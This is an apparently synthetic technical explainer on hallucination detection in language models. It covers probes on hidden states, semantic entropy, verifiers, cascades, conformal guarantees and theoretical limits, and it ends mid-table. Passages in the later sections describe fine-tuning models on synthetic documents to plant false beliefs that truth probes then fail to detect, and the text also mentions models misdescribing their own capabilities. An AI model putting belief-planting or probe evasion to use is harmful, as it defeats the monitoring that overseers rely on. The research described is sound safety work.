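# Detecting hallucinations in language models with internal-state monitors and verification modules

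## Terms and measures for hallucination monitors and verifiers

A large language model writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. This process does not guarantee that its sentences are true. A model can produce a wrong date or a court case that never took place as fluently as a correct answer, and readers often cannot tell the difference. Researchers use the term hallucination for generated content that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on.

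The two main tools for detecting hallucinations are internal-state monitors and verifiers. An internal-state monitor computes a score from the numbers inside the model as it processes or generates text. A verifier is a separate module that checks the output against documents, rules, the result of running code, or another model's judgement. Some systems combine the two and use the result to decide whether to show the user the answer. It is hard to say in general how reliable these detectors are, because the same detector can look excellent on one set of questions and close to useless on another.

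### Factuality, faithfulness and lying

A factuality error is a claim that is false about the world, such as a model's output that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, when it opened in 1889. A faithfulness error is a claim that the supplied document or context does not support, whether or not it is true. For example, a user might ask a model to summarize a company's annual report and get a summary that includes a founding date found nowhere in the report. Even if the date is correct, it is a faithfulness error because the user asked what the report contains.

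The difference matters for detection because missing evidence means different things in the two cases. If the report does not mention the founding date, any date the model gives is unfaithful to the report. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that when a web search finds nothing about a claim, its truth is still unknown.

Counting errors requires first deciding what counts as true. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) makes that choice explicit by defining hallucination in terms of a reference world (the facts that hold), a view function (the part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Under this definition, a model hallucinates when it makes an observable claim that is false in the reference world.

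Lying, unlike hallucination, requires an aim to mislead. A false answer does not show that aim, even if the model gives it repeatedly.

### How often current models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates for leading models in late 2026 range from about 4% to more than 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what publishers count as a hallucination and which denominator they use.

The most useful public source is probably *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. It covers fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct (incorrect answers, partial answers and refusals).

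Under this definition, even the most accurate model can have a high hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the best accuracy on the test, 79%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, is 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. The remaining 9% or so are partial answers and refusals. The benchmark divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 12/21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, and *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) accordingly reported it as the model least likely to hallucinate.

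The rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, so a model can do well on it while knowing very little. On the previous version of the test, whose scores are not comparable, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. A change in how often a model abstains can also look like progress or decline depending on the measure. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

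OpenAI's "internal hallucination benchmark" probably counts false claims a model makes about its own capabilities, not errors about history or medicine. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists the benchmark under alignment, next to tests of whether the model respects restrictions. It also describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is about the ratio of the two rates. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the page that Astra's figure changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours of launch and later went back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation left out even the number of test items.

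OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of factual errors. OpenAI took conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing a factual error and had Astra answer them. It then counted how often the reply contained any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. The test can be used to compare models, but OpenAI warns against reading the absolute rates as everyday ones, because the sample consists of cases where earlier models had already failed.

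The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or responses. Aigazine relayed OpenAI figures from December 2025 for an older model, GPT-5.2, in which about 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. These figures are compatible. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven or eight independent claims will contain a wrong one about 6% of the time.

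Hallucination rates also vary by kind of question, which an average doesn't show. In HalluWorld's simulated grid maps, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had an overall hallucination rate of 5.0%, but its rate was 0.4% on questions about things directly visible on the map and 25.3% on questions about what would happen after some action, such as a fire or flood spreading. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, had a rate of 9.3% overall and 47.4% on these causal questions. These models are no longer the newest, but a sixtyfold gap within one model is a reason to distrust any single figure, including a low one.

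### What a probe reads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small network then transforms the result. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or an activation. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the latest token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

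When a model processes the words "The capital of Australia is", the hidden state at "is" mostly reflects that word in an early layer. In later layers, it has to contain information about Australia and capitals, because the model computes the next word from it. A mid-sized open model might have 32 layers and hidden states 4,096 numbers long. A 200-token answer then produces 32 × 200 = 6,400 hidden states, none of which the user sees.

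A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, here hallucination, from these vectors. The simplest version computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To train it, researchers collect answers that they have already labelled correct or incorrect and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They then fit w and b so that p comes out high for the incorrect answers. The language model itself does not change.

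A probe trained this way learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be falsehood. If the wrong answers in the training set mostly concern obscure people, a probe that detects obscurity will score well on that set but may fail on one where the errors have another cause.

Besides hidden states, the internal signals listed in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) include attention weights (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) and the raw scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. A monitor can instead use output confidence, a score computed only from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. A common choice is the entropy of the next-token distribution, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads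 out. In Pesaranghader and Li's example, a sentence about the Bank of Canada's interest rate could continue with "raise" (0.6), "cut" (0.3) or "hold" (0.1), which gives an entropy of about 0.90.

Token entropy makes a model look uncertain when it splits probability between synonyms such as "raise" and "increase". Semantic entropy addresses this. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and applies the entropy formula to the groups. If profits rose in four of five answers and fell in one, the semantic entropy is about 0.50. If all five agree, it is zero, even if they are false. Pesaranghader and Li stress that both kinds of entropy miss errors that the model repeats with confidence.

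Probes are appealing partly because hidden states may carry information that a model's wording does not. In particular, the wording may not reflect the model's internal uncertainty. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

### Generator, monitor, verifier, control module

A hybrid system has four parts. Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant for a precedent on late delivery of goods.

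1. The generator, an ordinary language model, writes a draft that names a case and a year.
2. The monitor scores the draft, either as a whole or piece by piece. Many monitors concentrate on entity spans, the runs of tokens that name a checkable detail such as a person, date or citation. Here the case name might get 0.83 and everything else less than 0.1.
3. The verifier looks up the case name in a legal database. It returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".
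4. The control module applies a rule to the result. It might release a supported citation, send a contradicted one back to the generator for correction, and withhold one that the verifier could not find.

In this example, a monitor that takes little compute selects what the slower verifier checks. This arrangement is called a cascade. Other systems verify everything without a monitor, or act on the monitor's score alone. A control module can also intervene during generation, by adding a vector to the hidden states (steering) or by stopping the generator before it finishes the sentence.

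The control module is a separate part because the same score can require different actions. A score of 0.83 on a case name calls for a lookup, but if the score is for a drug dose and no database is available, the system may need to withhold the answer. The right action also depends on the cause of the error. If the model gives a central bank's rate as 4.25% and the bank's own website lists 5.00%, the training data is probably out of date, and fetching the current figure fixes the error. Pesaranghader and Li build their framework around this point, as a loop that detects an error, guesses its cause and then applies a repair suited to that cause.

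People call the arrangement hybrid reasoning because the final answer rests on two different kinds of inference. The generator and the probe work by learned statistical association, and nobody can see directly why they gave a particular result. A database lookup, a rule or a program run is an explicit step that a person can inspect and repeat. The label fits less well when the verifier is another language model, since its judgement is also a learned association. Some companies use the same phrase for a different idea, a single model that can either answer at once or think at length first.

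The parts have quite different requirements:

| Component | Access to the model | Labelled examples | Outside evidence | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Token probabilities | Only to set a threshold | None | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy | Text of several samples | Only to set a threshold | None | Several more generations |
| Probe | Hidden states | Needed for training | None | Almost none |
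| Verifier | Text only | Often none | Needed, unless it relies on a model's own judgement | A search, a program run or a model call |
| Control module | Text, or hidden states if it steers | To set thresholds | None of its own | Depends on the action |

Detection methods differ most in the access to the model they require. Customers who use a model only through its developer's interface usually cannot see its hidden states, so Pesaranghader and Li expect internal monitoring to suit in-house teams more than external validators. One workaround is to feed the finished text to a second, open model and measure that model's entropy. This takes little computation, but it measures how unpredictable the text is to the second model, which may have learned different things than the model that wrote it.

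### Measuring a detector

A hypothetical detector checks 1,000 claims, 100 of which are false. It catches 70% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are actually false, here 70 out of 160, or 44%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the detector flags only 10% of true claims, because there are nine times as many true claims as false ones.

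Precision therefore falls as the generator makes fewer errors. At the 0.8% false-claim rate in the GPT-5.2 figures, 8 of every 1,000 claims would be false. The same detector would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 99 true claims. Its precision would be roughly 5%, so a reviewer would read about nineteen flagged claims for each real error found.

Most research papers instead report AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct item, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and chance is 0.5. AUC needs no threshold and does not change with the share of false claims. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a weaker guide to how well one will work in use. If the detector above gives only a yes or a no, its AUC is 0.80 whether its precision is 44% or 5%.

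When a control module decides which items to release, coverage is the share it releases, and selective risk is the share of released items that are wrong. If the module withholds everything the detector flags, it releases 840 of the 1,000 claims, a coverage of 84%. Of those, 30 are false, so the selective risk is 3.6%, compared with 10% if it released everything. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the detector's scores are informative. On Omniscience, leaving partial answers aside, Claude Fable 5.2 had a coverage of about 91% and a selective risk of about 13%, which is easier to interpret than its hallucination rate of 57%.

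Finally, a detector is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities: among claims that it scores at 0.8, about 80% should really be false. AUC does not test this. Halving every score leaves the order of the claims, and so the AUC, exactly as it was, but a rule such as "withhold anything above 0.5" would now let almost everything through. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which applies to a model's confidence in its own answers as well as to a detector's scores. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and computes

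ECE = Σ s × |a − c|

where, for each bin, s is the share of all predictions that fall in it, a is the fraction that turned out correct, and c is the average confidence. Suppose a model is 92% confident on average in its top bin but right only 75% of the time. The gap is 0.17, and if the bin holds a fifth of all predictions, it adds 0.034 to the total. Pesaranghader and Li recommend the measure for exposing models that are confidently wrong, which entropy misses. It does so only in aggregate, though, and only on answers that someone has already labelled. A high ECE is a warning that a model's confidence runs ahead of its accuracy, but it cannot pick out which of today's answers is the wrong one.

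## Theoretical limits on detection

Several theoretical papers argue that models cannot avoid hallucinating, or that no detector can catch every hallucination. Most of these results rule out perfection under assumptions that do not hold for practical detectors, so they are little help in predicting whether a probe can reach an AUC of 0.9 on medical questions. In practice, the most important limit is probably that a probe cannot use information the model does not contain.

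### Generating errors and classifying statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate a model's error rate to its ability to tell valid statements from invalid ones. They consider a base model, which has learned to predict text from a large corpus but has had no further training as an assistant. They turn it into a classifier by looking at the probability it gives to a statement. The statement counts as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The test set is half valid statements and half errors drawn at random. They then prove that

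err ≥ 2·err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong.
- err_IIV is the share of the test set that the classifier gets wrong (IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their true frequency in the source of the training text.

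For example, suppose the training text omits the birthdays of a group of people, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test set. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

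For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This extends an earlier result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) to models that receive prompts and can decline to answer.

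The argument assumes that the training data contain no errors, which favors the model, and that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small in base models, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can make δ large. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and it satisfies the inequality because its δ is close to 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucinations "inevitable only for base models". A system that looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise declines to answer would never hallucinate.

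The bound applies to generators and implies very little about detectors. Its classifier only applies a threshold to the model's own probability, whereas a probe learns from labelled hidden states and a verifier can consult a register of births. Detection is easy in the birthday example. Repeated samples would give different dates, so semantic entropy would be high, and a detector that flagged every date would be right 99.7% of the time. Errors are harder to detect when the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer.

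### Learning from correct statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) formalize hallucination detection in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They define a "language" as the set of all true statements in one possible world. The detector has a list of candidate worlds and can check whether a given statement is true in any of them, but it is not told which world is the actual one. It receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, and it can check whether the language model would output a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the language model ever outputs anything false. It succeeds "in the limit" if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

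Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when language identification is possible, which means working out from the same examples which world is the actual one. The proof has two directions:

- If the detector can identify the actual world, it can go through all statements in order and look for one that the model outputs and that is false in that world.
- If a detector exists, one can use it to identify the world. One discards every candidate that lacks one of the examples, then gives each remaining candidate to the detector as if it were a language model's output. The detector eventually flags any candidate that contains falsehoods. The first candidate to pass both tests is the actual world.

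Identification is impossible for most collections of languages. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) gives the regular languages, a very simple class of formal languages, as an example.

True examples alone can never rule out that more statements are true. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, and either every number is "true" or only those up to some unknown limit are. The language model outputs every number. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly until it guesses "hallucinates", which it must eventually do in case 1 is the only true number. The adversary then does the same with 2, then 3, and so on. If at some number the detector never makes that guess, it stays wrong in the case where that number is the limit. Otherwise, it sees every number and guesses "hallucinates" infinitely often in the case where the model is always right.

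Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which each language contains the multiples of one number, and write that detection is impossible there. This seems to be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the examples equals that number after finitely many steps, which identifies the language. The theorem does not depend on the illustration.

Detection in the limit becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector checks whether the model would output each of these statements. Every false statement eventually arrives, so the detector will find any hallucination the model can produce.

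The negative result therefore applies to a detector that learns only from true text, such as one that flags whatever looks unlike an encyclopedia. It doesn't apply to probes trained on labelled errors, or to a verifier that can look up what is true. The positive result is also limited, because the procedure relies on every falsehood eventually appearing with a label, while a probe has to judge claims that nobody has labelled. The theorem also concerns a single verdict on the whole model, without prompts, but a practical detector has to judge individual claims. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels.

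They also ask whether detection becomes easier if the detector only has to decide whether hallucinations exceed some rate. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) have since studied such rates for generators in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, and found that a generator allowed to keep making errors forever, even at a long-run rate of zero, can generate from some collections that it otherwise could not. Their result does not settle the question for detectors.

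### A truth probe and the liar paradox

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) applies an argument by the logician Alfred Tarski to truth probes. Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a predicate that is correct about the truth of all its own sentences. Jansma's version uses the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument applies to any language that can describe the probe and its outputs, including English.

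Truth scores between 0 and 1 avoid only some contradictions. "This sentence is not true" can consistently receive 0.5, because 0.5 solves x = 1 − x. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" still leads to a contradiction.

This argument from self-reference does not seem to apply to detectors for ordinary factual claims. Whether the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 doesn't depend on any probe's output, so no contradiction arises. The argument proves that a probe must be wrong about some sentences that mention it, but does not rule out perfect accuracy on towers, drug doses and court cases. It also extends beyond internal-state monitors to human fact-checkers, none of whom could correctly approve the sentence "No fact-checker will ever approve this sentence".

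Jansma's small experiment fits this reading. A probe on the model Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 labelled sentences, classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, with an AUC of 0.98. Its scores were erratic on sentences about the probe, but it classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly. The ordinary sentences it got wrong were about arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Those errors, which don't involve self-reference, are more worrying for a practical detector.

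*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a related construction to argue that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, and that a second language model cannot remove all the errors because the theorem applies to it too. The theorem does not establish how often users would encounter these errors, and it is consistent with a checker that removes 90% of them.

### The information limit

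If a false answer and a true one produce the same hidden state, a probe must give them the same score. *SIFT* (2026) proves the general point for detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Such a detector computes a score g(R), where R is everything it reads. If two cases have the same R, they have the same g(R), so no threshold can separate them, however much data the detector is trained on.

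A model's hidden states for true and false statements are rarely identical, but they can overlap so much that a probe does little better than chance. If much of a model's training text gives the same wrong year for a treaty, the model may recall that year just as it recalls correct ones, and its hidden states may contain no sign of the error. A verifier that looks up the treaty in an archive has information the model lacks.

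Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested detectors on wrong answers that rely on associations with the subject of the prompt. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. The same association gives the right answer to where Obama studied. To find such errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and checked whether its prediction changed a lot. For LLaMA-3-8B, detectors had AUCs of about 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors.

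An overall AUC can be high despite this weakness, because it is the average of the AUCs on each type of error, weighted by how common the type is. In the LLaMA data, 1,406 of 8,787 wrong answers (16%) relied on an association. A detector with an AUC of 0.6 on those and 0.9 on the rest would have an overall AUC of 0.85. The weakness affects more answers about well-known subjects, since association errors were 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

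The limit is a matter of degree, though. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. As expected, semantic entropy was useless on these, with AUCs of 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset still reached 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied between samples. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the range for repeated errors to 0.81 to 0.93. The second model has learned different things, so it provides outside information even without a database.

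A more direct test is to plant a falsehood in a model and check whether a probe detects it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with a false claim, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, a probe trained on unrelated true and false statements mostly classified the planted claim as true and the correct one as false.

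Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, using a smaller model and testing on topics left out of training. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about plausible earlier events. So planted falsehoods often remain detectable when an ordinary truth probe misclassifies them, but even a linear probe trained to find them may miss the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues note that the successful probes may also have relied partly on quirks of the synthetic documents.

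Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar pattern with another method. They translated a model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but not when a model had learned that fact from fine-tuning documents. Sutradhar and Roger also fine-tuned a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in the prompt before its document. This model processed a new false fact stated in the same format like a true one, so the signal can disappear even for false facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

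Planted facts are an artificial case, and natural errors may leave more of a trace. The limit should also be looser for faithfulness errors, because the model's input includes the document that its answer contradicts. Verifiers are limited by their own sources. An archive may be wrong or lack the relevant information, and a second language model may have learned the same falsehood from the same websites.

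### Conformal guarantees

A detector with blind spots can still support a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to delete doubtful claims from a model's answers so that, with a chosen probability, everything left in an answer is true. The method works as follows:

1. Collect answers to n calibration questions, split each answer into separate claims, and have people label every claim as true or false.
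2. Score every claim with some measure of confidence.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold above which all the remaining claims are true.
4. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below this threshold.

With 50 calibration questions and α = 10%, the position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46. A new question has its own lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 50, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 46/51, or 90.2%, chance that its threshold is no higher than the 46th calibration threshold, which would make every claim left in the answer true.

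The proof works for any scoring method, including random numbers, but a poor score requires a threshold so high that it removes most of the content. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 and a score based on how often a claim recurred in other samples. They raised the share of biographies without a false claim from under a third to about 80%, and kept about half of the claims. The guarantee alone does not make the output useful, because an empty answer counts as correct.

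The guarantee is also an average over questions and over possible calibration sets. A system could meet a 90% target while being right 99% of the time about famous people and much less often about obscure ones. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data at random, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across calibration sets.

The guarantee may not hold when the data change because the ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with any calibration question would not change the probabilities. If users start asking harder questions or the developer updates the model, the new thresholds will tend to rank higher than the old ones, and the figure of 46/51 no longer holds. For example, *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports an error rate of 14.8% against a target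 of 5% after calibrating on arithmetic and testing on word problems.

Recalibration can restore the guarantee, but it has drawbacks. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and factuality fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back up but left many more answers empty. This method also required a good estimate of how many false claims to expect.

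### Recall and precision in a cascade

A cascade overcomes the probe's information limit only for the claims that the probe passes on. The hypothetical probe in the previous section flagged 160 of 1,000 claims, 70 false and 90 true. Suppose a verifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate checks those 160. It confirms 0.90 × 70 = 63 of the false claims as errors and wrongly confirms 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 of the true ones. The cascade therefore catches 63 of the 100 false claims, for a final recall of 63%, and its precision is 63/67.5, or about 93%.

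| System | Claims the verifier checks | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 70 | 90 | 70% | 44% |
| Verifier on everything | 1,000 | 90 | 45 | 90% | 67% |
| Cascade, independent errors | 160 | 63 | 4.5 | 63% | 93% |
| Cascade, shared false alarms | 160 | 63 | 27 | 63% | 70% |

The cascade needs 84% fewer checks than verifying everything and has much higher precision, but it misses more errors. Even a perfect verifier could not raise the cascade's recall above 70%, because the other 30 false claims never reach the verifier. These may well include confident falsehoods that leave little trace in the hidden states. A database lookup might have caught them.

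The 93% figure assumes that the verifier is no more likely to be wrong about true claims that the probe has flagged than about other true claims. That may be optimistic, because a true claim about an obscure person could both trigger the probe and be missing from the verifier's database. If the verifier wrongly confirms 30% of the probe's false alarms, it flags 27 true claims instead of 4.5, and precision falls to 63/90, or 70%.

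The verifier's advertised error rate would not show this. Suppose it would wrongly flag 27 of the 90 true claims that the probe flagged and 18 of the other 810. Its false positive rate is still 45 out of 900, or 5%.

Shared errors matter even more when false claims are rare. If only 0.8% of claims are false, as in the GPT-5.2 figures, the cascade's precision is about 50% with independent errors and about 14% with the shared false alarms.

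Using a different model as the verifier may help. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer consistently, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But the cascade's precision depends on how often the probe and verifier both flag a true claim, which this result doesn't measure. To estimate it, a developer would have to test the verifier on true claims that the probe has flagged.

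## Experiments that predict wrong short answers from hidden states

Most tests of probes use short factual questions, because short answers are easy to mark as right or wrong. When researchers train and test a probe on questions from the same dataset, they usually report AUCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. Probes tend to do better when they can read the answer as well as the question, and which token they read seems to matter more than how complex the classifier is. These AUCs probably overstate how well the probes would do on other data, since held-out questions from one dataset resemble the training questions in many ways unrelated to truth.

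### The standard experiment

The usual procedure is close to the one that Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, followed:

1. Take questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" (Hartford).
2. Have the model answer each question in its own words.
3. Compare each answer with the known one and label it right (y = 0) or wrong (y = 1). Orgad and colleagues leave out refusals.
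4. Save the hidden state h at one layer and one token, for example the last token of the answer.
5. Fit a classifier on some of the answers, use others to choose the layer, and measure the AUC on the rest.

The classifier is often the simple probe introduced earlier, pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is called logistic regression. Training chooses the w and b that minimize

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

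The sum penalizes confident mistakes. A wrong answer with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to it, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The last term, called L2 regularization, keeps the weights small. Without it, the classifier can fit chance patterns in the training data, because a hidden state may have 4,096 numbers and the training set only a few thousand answers.

A program can label a model's answer as right or wrong by checking whether the known answer appears in the text, but a model that reasons aloud may mention the right answer and then settle on a wrong one. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore used GPT-4o to compare the answers. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) gave each answer two labels, one from text matching and a similarity score, and the other from a small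 language model that judged whether the source passage supported the answer. The researchers trained their probes on the second label. These probes can run without the judge, but they have learned to predict its verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

### Early probes

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two ways for a model to assess itself. In one, they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability the model gave to "True". In the other, they trained the model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know".

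To train P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small output at the question's last token and fine-tuned the whole model along with it, so this was not strictly a probe. With a model of 52 billion parameters, P(IK) had an AUC of 0.86 on held-out questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. Relevant evidence in the prompt could also raise the score. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's score rose from 18% to 78% if a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

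A score like this could measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, trained on different text. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average score was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's was 0.41 and B's was 0.48. So the score is partly specific to the model, but the gaps are small enough that general difficulty may account for much of the rest.

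In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a separate classifier, SAPLMA, on a language model's hidden states without changing the model. Despite the title, the experiment concerns false statements, not intent to mislead. They built 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. For most topics, they wrote a true sentence from one row of a table of facts ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by substituting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34").

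The language model read each sentence, and a small neural network with three hidden layers classified the sentence as true or false from the model's hidden state at the end. Azaria and Mitchell tested the classifier on each of six topics after training it on the other five. At each model's best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. The same classifier reached only 54% with BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that the wording alone was a weak signal of truth. With LLaMA-2, accuracy was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements, which Azaria and Mitchell suspect is because the model's training text contains more about cities.

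SAPLMA did less well on sentences the model had written than on those people had supplied. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, which three people checked. A SAPLMA classifier trained on the supplied sentences had an AUC of 0.76 at the best layer and 0.72 at the layer that had worked best on the supplied sentences. Its accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 was at most 64%, because it classified about 70% of the new sentences as true. Using some of the new sentences to choose the threshold raised accuracy to 71%. The scores were therefore more useful for ranking sentences than as probabilities, and a system that used them to withhold text would have needed recalibration.

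### Which token carries the signal

Early probes mostly read the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues suspected that this missed much of the signal when a model writes a full sentence. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. They call such tokens the exact answer tokens, since changing them would change whether the answer is correct.

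They tested four models on ten datasets and trained linear probes at different positions. The table gives AUCs for two of the models on trivia, Winobias (a test of what a pronoun refers to) and mathematics problems. The first row is for a simple measure of output confidence, the lowest raw token score within the exact answer.

| Detector | Mistral-7b, trivia | Mistral-7b, Winobias | Mistral-7b, math | Llama 3-8b, trivia | Llama 3-8b, Winobias | Llama 3-8b, math |
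|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
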